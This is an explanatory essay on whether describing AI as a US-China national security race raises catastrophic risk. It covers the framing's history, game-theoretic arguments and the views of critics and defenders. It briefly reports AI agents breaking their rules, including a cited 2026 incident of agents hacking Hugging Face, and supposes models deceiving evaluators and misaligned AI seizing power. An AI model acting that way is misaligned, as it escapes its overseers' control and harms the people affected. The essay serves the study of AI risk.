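# Does framing AI as a national security race raise catastrophic risk?

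## What race framing is and what it would mean for it to raise risk

American officials and AI companies often describe the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a race with China that one country will win. The Trump administration built its main AI policy document, the AI Action Plan, around this idea and released it on 23 July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, noted that the plan makes American dominance in AI a foundation of national security. The White House's online summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, opens with the claim that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The full text, as Asia Times quotes it, compares the contest to the space race and predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military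 benefits.

In September 2026 a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or be regulated. A day earlier Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

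Critics argue that this way of talking is itself dangerous because it gives governments and laboratories a reason to skimp on safety, deepens distrust between Washington and Beijing, and helps create the race it describes. Defenders answer that the rivalry is real whatever anyone calls it, that security agencies take dangerous technology seriously, and that a country with a clear lead could take the time to be careful. The dispute is hard to settle because talk of a race occurs alongside the rivalry between the two countries and commercial competition among AI companies, either of which could raise the risk even without such talk.

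### The terms of the dispute

Race framing means describing AI development as a contest between states that one will win and the others will lose. Ambition alone is not race framing, because a government can want to lead an industry without believing that second place means defeat. Digital Watch's *AI governmental initiatives* counts ten national AI strategies that openly aim at leadership, and cites Germany's wish to make "artificial intelligence made in Germany" a recognised mark of quality.

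The belief that second place means defeat rests on expectations about how AI will develop. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all of them. AGI could lead to superintelligence quickly, because AI that can do AI research could help build a successor that is even better at that research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how such an "intelligence explosion" might turn a modest lead into a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

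Whether anyone could gain such an advantage is an open question. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures available to a nuclear power. They also cite other analysts who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. If these sceptics are right, a country that came second could recover, and the word "race" wrongly implies that the outcome would be final.

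In a security dilemma, what one state does to protect itself makes another less safe, so both arm. Suppose two neighbouring countries each want only to be left alone. One moves tanks to the border to deter an invasion. Its neighbour cannot be sure the tanks won't be used to invade, so it brings up tanks of its own. The first country now faces a larger force and sends reinforcements. Although both governments acted defensively, they are in more danger than when the border was empty.

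Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that the available measurements of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments looking at the same facts may therefore reach different conclusions about who is ahead. This uncertainty leaves officials more room to rely on assumptions, and so on the story they already tell about their rival.

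Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, great-power war or permanent loss of human control over AI. People could lose control permanently through a control failure, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it in time. Rendall and colleagues say that present systems already knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them, citing investigations of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident was not catastrophic, but the fear is that the same behaviour could be in systems that people could no longer contain.

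In the study of international relations, securitisation is the political process by which officials and the public come to treat an issue as a matter of national security. Race framing usually brings securitisation with it, but a government can securitise AI without framing it as a race. It can guard and contain advanced AI as it would a dangerous pathogen, without supposing that anyone wins by having more of it. Much of the disagreement between critics and defenders is about whether, in practice, the security establishment would stay cautious while also wanting to win.

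### How the framing developed

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan aimed for China to match the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025 and be a world leader by 2030. American technology and defence circles noticed at once. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS sponsored an article in *The Atlantic* that presented the contest as at least as consequential as the space race.

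People have objected to this language almost since it came into use. Heather Roff, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) that competition across every sector of several economies is not an arms race. She also argued that describing it in military terms could lead governments to adopt policies that escalate the rivalry and make conflict more likely.

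In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, reported that the United States was not sufficiently prepared and that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans". According to Transformer, it recommended more federal money for AI research, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

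OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, and the perceived goal of the race began to change. Officials grew more worried about AGI, and policy circles in Washington came to believe that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, a reference to the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. That same year, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* that the free world's survival was at stake.

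The second Trump administration kept the race framing but changed what winning meant. Several of its officials doubted that AGI was near; Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea that it was imminent a harmful distraction. For David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI, winning meant the world running on American chips and software instead of Chinese ones. The Action Plan of July 2025 uses this version of the framing. In its preamble, which Computer Weekly reproduces, Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative.

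Transformer's history was written by a journalist who has co-written a paper on the subject with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the framing's earliest academic critics. The history emphasizes the interests of technology companies. Its dates and documents do not depend on that reading, but its suggestion that the companies' messages produced the policies does, and needs separate evidence.

### Talk of a race, a race, and a victory

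In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of the race narrative from the risks of an actual competitive race, a distinction on which this whole question depends. Their examples of risks included cutting corners on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. Ó hÉigeartaigh has also treated victory as a separate problem. His list of concerns about a race to AGI, in slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), includes "What if race is won?" alongside safety and international tension.

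Each of these dangers can occur without the others. If American legislators dropped a law on safety testing because they wrongly thought China was racing to build AGI, any resulting harm would come from talk of a race rather than an actual one. Two governments could run secret AGI programmes without ever mentioning a race in public, and their laboratories might still skip tests. A victory could be harmful even if every safety measure worked, because a state with obedient superintelligence and no rival to check it might use that power badly.

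Arguments against race framing often rely on the dangers of racing. Rendall and colleagues name three: a rival may win, the competition may lead to war, and humanity may lose control of the AI. These dangers count against describing AI as a race only if the description makes countries race, or race harder. Rendall and colleagues do think the United States could provoke a race that China does not yet seem intent on running, but that is a further claim about China's aims and reactions, with its own evidence for and against.

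Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also noted that race rhetoric reflects real changes in strategy. Research groups in industry were competing for a small pool of talent, and states such as China were announcing ambitions for global leadership. This makes the effects of the rhetoric hard to isolate, because if rivalry produces both race rhetoric and haste, the two will rise together even where the rhetoric has no effect.

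### The causal question

Race framing raises catastrophic risk only if it changes somebody's beliefs, those beliefs change what governments or laboratories do, and those actions make a catastrophe more likely. An article in Foreign Affairs (2019) argued that countries that believe they are racing will rush unsafe AI into use, and that this threatens each of them more than falling behind does.

Beliefs might have changed without the rhetoric. China's 2017 plan was public, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model strong enough to convince many Americans that the contest was close. An official who had never heard the word "race" could have concluded the same from either event. But framing can also work through people who do not believe it. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China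 to anything and you can get it done". A lobbyist or legislator who invokes China cynically needs only an audience that takes the claim seriously or fears looking weak if it objects.

Even a firm belief that AI is a race may not change what a government does. Chatham House (2023), the London think tank, said that calling AI a race may be an acceptable turn of phrase while a government is drafting its strategy. It saw the problem in implementation, when a state in a hurry may sidestep its own ethical rules. The Action Plan shows that calling AI a race does little to determine policy in advance. Its White House summary lists both removing "onerous regulation" and investing in AI control, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models) and methods for evaluating models.

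Companies also have reasons to hurry that have nothing to do with China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes the claim that the actual race to AGI is between mostly American companies. If so, a laboratory may cut a month of testing to beat a nearby competitor, and would do so whether or not officials called AI a national security race.

Race framing can also change conduct in ways that lower the risk. A laboratory that believes it is in a race may more closely guard its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who steals them can run the model. But it may also shorten its safety tests. The net effect depends on which response is larger and on the rivals' situation. In the strategic model of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a country that is behind gambles on a risky technology when hostility is high and it is close to the leader, and holds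 back when hostility is moderate or it is far behind. Framing that raises hostility could therefore be dangerous in one decade and make little difference in another.

To measure the framing's effect, one has to compare the actual world with one that has the same state rivalry and the same commercial competition but a different description of them. Let R(f, s, c) stand for the probability of catastrophe, where f is race framing, s is state rivalry and c is commercial competition, and each takes the value 1 if present and 0 if absent. The effect of the framing is then

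R(1, 1, 1) − R(0, 1, 1).

It is easy to mistake the framing's effect for R(1, 1, 1) − R(0, 0, 0), the difference in risk between today's world and one with no contest of any kind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 10 per cent in the actual world, 9 per cent if the contest were described differently, and 4 per cent if there were no contest at all. The contest and its framing together then add six percentage points, of which the framing accounts for one. If defenders of the framing are right that it brings security discipline to careless companies, the framing could even lower the risk.

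The two worlds being compared should start with the same level of rivalry and be free to diverge. Ó hÉigeartaigh warns that the story of a race towards decisive strategic advantage could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The same worry is central to an anthology that Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) published in June, as Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes. Holding rivalry equal throughout would rule out by definition the critics' main mechanism, in which talk of a race produces later rivalry.

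In the comparison world, American officials also know about China's chips, budgets and spies, and they still want to stay ahead. But they describe the competition as one that nobody conclusively wins, and a failure to control AI as a danger to both countries.

Nobody can observe the rivalry without the race framing, and the two have grown together since 2017, so their timing alone cannot separate their effects. The change of administration in 2025 comes closer to a test, because the race language carried over while its meaning shifted. Under Biden, officials who feared that China would reach AGI first tried to deny it chips. Under Trump, Sacks argued that it was better to have Chinese AI running on American chips, even as the Action Plan promised stricter enforcement of the chip controls. Trump also revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, and Sacks defended the decision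 by pointing to how competitive the race had become. The administration less inclined to believe in imminent AGI therefore invoked the race to remove rules. This is evidence against the simple view that the more apocalyptic version of the framing does the most damage to safety policy. An assessment of race framing therefore has to consider each version separately, including what each speaker thinks the winner gets.

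## The case that race framing makes catastrophe more likely

The critics' best argument addresses the most ambitious version of race framing, in which the first country to build superintelligence gains lasting dominance. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this claim for the sake of argument and try to show that even a government that holds this view has strong reasons to avoid a race.

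### The Manhattan Trap

Their reasoning can be set out as premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage over every state without it.
2. States act rationally, put their own survival first, and understand what superintelligence could do.
3. A rival would therefore see a superintelligence project as a threat to its existence, and might go to war to stop it.
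4. A system powerful enough to give such an advantage would be unusually hard to control, and losing control of it would be disastrous.
5. Even a fully controlled system would give the few people running it overwhelming power over their own country.
6. Conclusion: a race endangers the survival and political order of the states that run it, so each would prefer that nobody race.

A race could lead to war because superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence. Suppose the United States is a year away from a system that could disable China's nuclear forces. If Beijing waits, it will lose its ability to deter Washington. If it attacks American data centres now, with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, it risks retaliation but can hope the war stays limited. Katzke and Futerman think a government concerned with survival could rationally choose to attack. They cite a war game in which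 states that fell behind regularly used force, although players in a game risk much less than governments do.

They consider three ways a racing state might avoid this danger and reject them all. China might not have noticed how important superintelligence is, but then the United States would have no need to race. The United States might hide its project, but the project's energy use, supply chains and buildings would probably reveal it. Or China might not attack because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Spying creates a similar dilemma. If China can steal the model weights, the United States loses its lead, and if China cannot, it has more reason to use force.

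Katzke and Futerman argue that premise 1 raises the risk of a loss of control, but they take no position on how likely that loss is overall. A system that could overwhelm foreign armies could also overwhelm the state that built it. To beat rivals' AI as well as their armies, the system would probably have to become more capable very quickly, perhaps because AI had taken over AI research. Methods that controlled one system might then fail on the next, and developers would have little time to invent better ones.

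Racing to build superintelligence could endanger American democracy, even though Americans who favour a race often want to stop an authoritarian government from dominating the world. A company or security agency that controlled superintelligence would have the same advantage over Congress and the courts as over China, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman say such a system would need to put constitutional principles above its operators' orders, much as soldiers should refuse illegal commands. They doubt that anyone could do the necessary work during a fast, secret race.

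### A rival that will not stop

These dangers threaten any state that builds superintelligence, including one that races alone. The argument therefore shows that a mutual race is bad for both sides, and also that a state does better to hold back if its rival is willing to do the same. It does not show that a state should hold back while its rival races.

Katzke and Futerman concede that a government may choose to build superintelligence despite the risk of losing control of it. In their example, the United States is close to building superintelligence and thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling it and a 10 per cent chance of a loss of control that threatens human survival. It also believes that if it does not build superintelligence, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, and it considers a decisive Chinese advantage as bad as a loss of control. A government that thinks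 this way will build, because it prefers a 10 per cent chance of disaster to a 20 per cent chance.

The example also shows how race framing could do harm. Suppose the whole 20 per cent is the risk of a Chinese victory. American officials should then wait if they thought that outcome less than half as bad as losing control of superintelligence, or if they put the chance of China building it below 10 per cent. Race framing makes a Chinese victory seem both worse and more likely, because it presents defeat as final and the rival as determined to win. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable, which the three compare to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

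Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to race only if the other does, and both do best if neither races. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their model, each state gets 10 points if neither races and 1 if both do. A state that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0.

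Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better when

10p > 1 + p, that is, when p > 1/9.

With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees at least a 12 per cent chance that its rival will too. The numbers are only illustrative, but the type of game matters for race framing. In a prisoner's dilemma, talk of a race makes no difference to the outcome, since both sides would race anyway. In a trust dilemma, two governments that both want restraint can end up racing because each is convinced that the other will race. This can happen even if both are as rational and well informed about AI as premise 2 requires, because neither can be sure of the other's intentions.

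The trap also depends on governments wanting security, as Katzke and Futerman assume they do. A government that wanted supremacy for its own sake might prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, which would turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. The preamble to the American AI Action Plan gives some reason to worry about this, since it makes unchallenged technological dominance a goal. However, Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from an effort to stay ahead in technology generally, so their argument has less force against the commercial race framing that David Sacks favoured.

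### Smaller gains and larger costs

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) first grants that the winner of the race would gain a decisive advantage, but later questions this. The advantage may depend on the size of the lead. A country with AI at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Advocates of racing seem instead to imagine a level of AI that would dominate everything below it.

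A large lead would be hard to keep. On a five-level scale of computer security, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three, while only level five would reliably stop the best-resourced state hackers. A rival that could not steal the leader's model might sabotage or bomb its data centres. An intelligence explosion could create a large lead before anyone reacted, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case the lead would give it no advantage.

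On the cost side, they list five kinds of catastrophe, each of which could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- AI with goals its makers did not intend seizes power.
- People who control obedient AI use it to dominate everyone else.
- A state starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- Rapid disruptions pile up until societies can no longer recover.
- People gradually hand over power to AI systems, each of which does what its user asks.

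Solving the alignment problem, which means getting AI to act as its developers and users intend, would directly prevent only the first of these outcomes. Preventing the others also requires laws, treaties and institutions, which faster AI progress does little to speed up. Several of these outcomes could happen long after the first AGI is built, so reaching AGI first would not make a country safe.

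Advocates of racing reply that faster progress helps safety research, because researchers need powerful systems to study and can use them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each generation of systems, so they will have done less safety work by the time AI reaches any given level. This holds only if monthly safety work stays about the same. A race that doubled the number of safety researchers, human or AI, could make up the difference. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the reverse, since competitors have reason to assign most of their people and AI systems to making AI more capable.

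They sum up their argument in a series of payoff tables. The first is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how they think advocates see the race, and the last is a trust dilemma like Katzke and Futerman's.

| Outcome for one state | Racing advocates' view | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final view | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
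| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of the rival's restraint needed for holding back to pay | No chance is high enough | Above 33% | Above 11% |

The last row gives the result of the calculation above for each set of payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers matters, so the percentages illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates.

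The difference between the two views depends heavily on the benefits of cooperation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lower the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of its dangers, then lower the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner might not dominate. After these changes, a state whose rival holds back gets 3 points whether or not it races. A state whose rival races still does better by racing, so racing is never the worse choice. Holding back becomes the better reply to a restrained rival only when they raise the payoff of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation. Someone who accepts everything they say about the dangers but thinks cooperation with China would achieve little could therefore still favour racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't consider that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival, which would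 strengthen their case.

They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens. They think this situation is unrealistic because a state's choice affects its rival's, and racing persuades the rival that racing is necessary. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that advocates more often say China would race regardless than that a race would be worth starting. If China would race regardless, American restraint would lose much of its value, though a race could still leave both countries worse off than before.

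### From racing to war or a loss of control

Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States could lose a race it had provoked. They also fear that a race could lead to war, but they are more doubtful than Katzke and Futerman that a state would go to war to stop a rival's AI project. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear power over data centres that look harmless. An attack would become more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. Even if neither side attacked the other's AI projects, a race could make war more likely by speeding up the automation of weapons and leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis. A state that was falling behind might even let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips,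 is already a likely place for a crisis to begin.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes a disagreement about whether speed itself is dangerous. In "Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster", the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage describes a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides escalate a conflict before people can stop it. He compares it to the stock market's flash crash of 2010. Sarah Kreps argues that the greater danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, and that fast development could shorten it. But she also wants development to be open, and criticises treating AGI as a secret weapon for whoever builds it first. Her argument therefore supports fast development more than it supports race framing.

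The most direct way a race could lead to a control failure is by leaving less time for alignment research, since AI is faster to build without safety work. If a laboratory's tests suggest that a new model is deceiving its evaluators, fear of losing the race gives the laboratory a reason to patch the visible problem and carry on instead of stopping to find the cause. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much safety research consists of tests like these, which are of little use to a developer that feels unable to stop after a bad result.

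A race also diverts resources from safety research, which needs some of the same skilled people and computing power as building the next model. Brundage thinks competition is already making companies cut corners. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. He also reports that external testing before a release now tends to last days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for months, though he attributes part of the change to better testing processes. These examples come from competition between companies, so they support the claim that racing weakens safety but don't show that talk of a race with China adds to the problem.

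Secrecy makes mistakes harder to catch. A laboratory that hides its methods from China will probably also hide them from outside scientists and legislators, who might notice a danger that its own staff missed. A government could protect model weights and still publish safety results, but in a race it may worry that the results would reveal to a rival what its systems can do.

Less cooperation means that each country has to solve the same safety problems alone. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would make joint research much harder, but that countries would still have a reason to share their solutions, because none benefits when a rival loses control of superintelligence. During the Cold War, for example, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

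Finally, the least cautious developer may determine the risk for everyone. If several developers can each build a dangerous system, just one wrongly judging its system safe could cause a catastrophe. If ten developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of making this mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, including several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. A race makes this problem worse, because cautious developers may lower their standards to keep up. But race framing could also lead a government to merge its companies into a single project, leaving fewer developers to make the mistake.

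Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that the United States could avoid these problems by building a large lead and then using part of it to slow down and work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking. They say it also assumes that the American government would want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that under President Trump.

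### The narrative as a danger in itself

Most of these arguments are about racing, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* makes a claim about the narrative. The fiction is the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence in order to gain lasting dominance. He concludes, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". This could be true even if the two countries compete intensely over chips, talent and markets.

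He warns of a self-fulfilling prophecy, but according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, he also argues that the race story does harm even if it never provokes China into racing, because the mistrust it creates destroys chances to cooperate on AI.

Race framing can also change what people consider a risk. Transformer quotes an essay against AI safety regulation in which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI" is that China achieves global dominance. Anyone who accepts this will see a safety rule that slows American companies as a danger. The rule's supporters then have to show that it prevents something worse than a Chinese victory.

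The critics' case therefore has a domestic route, in which race framing makes American companies and officials less careful, and a route through China, in which it provokes a rival or makes cooperation harder. Both routes need the following to be true:

- Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and more time, care or cooperation would make one less likely.
- Race framing changes what powerful people believe or can get approved, beyond what the rivalry and commercial competition would have done anyway.
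- The resulting haste and mistrust add more risk than any extra security or government oversight removes.

The route through China needs two further things to be true:

- China is not already committed to racing, and what it does depends partly on what it expects the United States to do.
- Both governments value restraint or cooperation enough to choose it if they believe the other will.

If China would race regardless, most of the critics' argument for the second route fails, but their argument for the first still holds, because an American laboratory that skips a safety test takes the same risk whether or not China races.

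## The case that national security competition can make AI safer

Defenders of race framing start from the claim that China would race whatever the United States did, which, if true, greatly weakens the critics' argument. The defenders hold that calling the rivalry a race only describes what already exists. In their view, an American government that denied the rivalry would let a state that is less careful, more repressive, or both determine the outcome. If they are right, the world would be more dangerous with the same rivalry but no race framing.

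### Does the framing merely describe the rivalry?

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes this case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought Americans were complacent about China because its models trailed theirs, so he examined what China would need to compete. Huawei's AI chip gave two to three times less performance for the money than an equivalent Nvidia chip, but he thought a determined state could bear the extra cost. The largest training runs would also need vast amounts of electricity, and in ten years China had added about as much generating capacity as the whole United States has. America's main advantage was in algorithms, which he believed Chinese spies could easily steal.

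In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei argues that if every company in the democracies stopped work, authoritarian countries would keep going, because the technology is so valuable and nobody could enforce an agreement. Restraint would then change who builds advanced AI first without preventing it. Aschenbrenner argues that China might take fewer precautions, and that if it stole an American model that could do AI research and ran it with less care, it could reach superintelligence first.

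Both men also fear what a dictatorship would do with AI it fully controlled. Dictators today depend on soldiers and police who sometimes refuse orders, and obedient machines would remove that check. Aschenbrenner thinks this could make a dictatorship permanent. He says he objects partly because he does not know which values are right and wants people to remain able to correct their mistakes.

A permanent dictatorship would be terrible, but it need not involve mass death, a great-power war or a loss of human control over AI. To show that competing with China lowers those risks, defenders have to show that China would be the more careless developer. They offer less support for this claim. Aschenbrenner raises it only as a possibility, and Amodei worries mainly about repression and conquest by the Chinese government rather than careless engineering.

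The claim that race framing describes an existing race also has a timing problem. Aschenbrenner wrote about what China would do "once the CCP wakes up to AGI", so in 2024 he was still predicting a race. He expected technical progress to cause this awakening, as AI began to automate software engineering and companies built trillion-dollar data centres. On that view, American rhetoric hardly matters. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply to his essay, calls his narrative "performative", meaning that it helps create the dangerous world it claims to describe. The two sides disagree about whether Beijing responds mainly to the technology or to what Americans say and do about it.

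Aschenbrenner also has to show that a lead would be decisive. He compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991, which he attributes to weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition had 292 deaths while Iraq had at least 20,000. He thinks that such a lead in superintelligence might even let the leading side find and disable a rival's nuclear weapons.

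Defenders also disagree about what winning means. David Sacks favoured selling chips to China, which Amodei compares to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings.

### Treating loss of control as a security threat

Armed forces and weapons laboratories are used to handling things that can kill their owners, such as nuclear warheads and live pathogens. If security officials believed that an AI system might escape its operators' control, they would probably treat it as another such hazard. Company managers who see a worrying test result also have a launch date to meet, whereas security officials' job is to imagine the worst outcome and prepare for it.

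Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*. Philip Zelikow was counsellor of the State Department, and his co-authors include Jason Matheny, who worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House, and Eric Schmidt. They want the American government to take formal responsibility for judging both what hostile people and states could do with the most advanced models and the threat of "loss of control of a misaligned, highly capable model". They take no position on whether AGI is near, so an official who thinks it is decades away could still support their programme.

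Zelikow and colleagues compare work on dangerous AI to vaccine research, in which scientists often have to handle dangerous pathogens and do so in high-containment laboratories under strict rules. They expect this AI work to need similar safeguards, and the government to regulate its own evaluators as well. They also want governments to prepare options for when AI begins to improve itself, including extraordinary measures to secure the most advanced models.

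A focus on national security may make AI safer even if officials worry little about losing control of it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a system of government testing that is driven mainly by the fear that AI will help people make cyberweapons and biological weapons, but that also covers loss of control. An official who cares only about terrorists may therefore provide the experts, secure computers and access to unreleased models that evaluators need to check whether a model resists its operators.

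Amodei asks his readers to imagine being a national security adviser in about 2027, when a "country" of 50 million geniuses suddenly appears in a data centre. His first question for the adviser is whether this country is hostile. He thinks a competent official would report it as perhaps the most serious security threat in a century. But Amodei, who heads an AI company, is imagining the official's response. In the same essay he complains that many American policymakers seem unconcerned, and that some deny AI poses any risks.

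The argument works only if officials become convinced that control failures are a real danger, have the expertise and legal power to stop a project, and are willing to stop it even when a rival might benefit. Zelikow and colleagues wrote at the end of 2024 that governments lacked the technical teams and infrastructure for the most demanding evaluations. Funding can build expertise, and a law could grant the power to stop projects. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes a proposal of this kind that Amodei published in June 2026. Independent assessors would test powerful models, and the state could block or reverse the release of any that posed an unacceptable risk of cyberattack, biological weapons or loss of control, or that could automate research that would speed up these dangers.

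None of this requires framing AI as a race. A government could test models and block dangerous ones without mentioning China, as it does with medicines. Fear of China may make testing easier to fund, but it also gives officials a reason to overrule their own testers. It can even lead them to create new dangers. Zelikow and colleagues want the United States and its allies to build some models specifically for their capacity to do terrible harm, to learn what an enemy might do. They call this a "fraught, humbling, and morally challenging necessity". A safety agency with no enemy in mind would have less reason to build such models. To know how often security institutions have put safety before rivalry, we would have to look at their record as well as their mission.

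### Protecting the weights

A lead in AI helps little if a rival can copy it. Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote that the leading American laboratories "treat security as an afterthought" and were in effect giving China the secrets of AGI. He argued that someone who knew the main algorithmic ideas could pass them on in an hour-long call, and that a thief who took the weights would not need to train a model at all. Some people reply that stolen ideas are of little use without the practical knowledge of the engineers who developed them, but Aschenbrenner argues that Chinese laboratories have most of that knowledge because they can already train large models.

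Companies have a financial reason to spend too little on security. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it would cost a company $2 billion to protect its weights from the best state hackers, and that a theft would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $50 billion. The company would save money by leaving the weights exposed, even if theft were certain. Amodei describes a similar problem with the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping people make biological weapons. These filters account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some models, and he worries that competitors will save money by dropping theirs.

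A government could require better security or help provide it. Zelikow and colleagues point out that governments know how to vet staff, protect data, seal off facilities and catch spies, at least "on their good days". They cite research from RAND, the think tank Matheny leads, which found that companies probably could not reach the highest of RAND's five security levels without significant government help. Security agencies also divide secret work into compartments, so that each employee sees only the part they need and a single spy cannot take everything.

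Better protection of model weights would make catastrophe less likely even if China were not competing. Stolen weights could let North Korea or a terrorist group use a model with none of its safeguards. Theft also adds another developer who might lose control of a system, and nobody could take the weights back because they can be copied without limit. A leader with secure weights can also spend time on safety tests without a thief using that time to catch up.

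This argument depends on theft being a major way for rivals to catch up. Securing servers does not stop a rival from making the same discoveries itself or using models that companies release openly. Zelikow and colleagues say the Chinese military already uses Llama 3, a model whose weights Meta published. They favour a presumption against publishing the weights of the most advanced models unless independent evaluators have tested them. But the Trump administration's AI Action Plan endorses open-weight models, so a government that emphasizes winning the race has not fully adopted this safeguard.

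The argument requires only a risk of theft and a government able to prevent it, so it applies with or without a race. Race framing could also make good security harder. AI companies employ researchers from many countries, and Zelikow and colleagues warn that enough of these people must believe their work makes many countries safer, rather than only serving one country's interests. They add that American rules on sharing military technology tend to obstruct work with allies. They favour a coalition of countries under civilian leadership, and prefer partnership with companies to nationalisation.

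### Using a lead to slow down

Aschenbrenner agrees with the critics that a close race would be extremely dangerous. He writes that with a two-month lead, the United States would have no margin for safety and would almost certainly rush through an intelligence explosion for fear of China. With a two-year lead, it could "cash in" part of the lead. It might pause for six months in the middle of the explosion to make sure its systems were under control, or move much of its computing power from building more capable AI to alignment research.

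If L is the lead and d is the length of the pause, and the rival keeps working at the same pace without stealing anything, then the lead after the pause is

L − d.

A six-month pause would leave the United States 18 months ahead if it started with a 24-month lead, but four months behind if it started with a two-month lead.

Amodei wants to gain time by denying China advanced chips and the machines that make them, which he thinks would slow authoritarian countries for a few years. Democracies could then use this time to build powerful AI more carefully. Under his plan, the leader can begin to take more care as soon as the controls work, rather than having to move fast first in order to slow down later, as in Aschenbrenner's plan.

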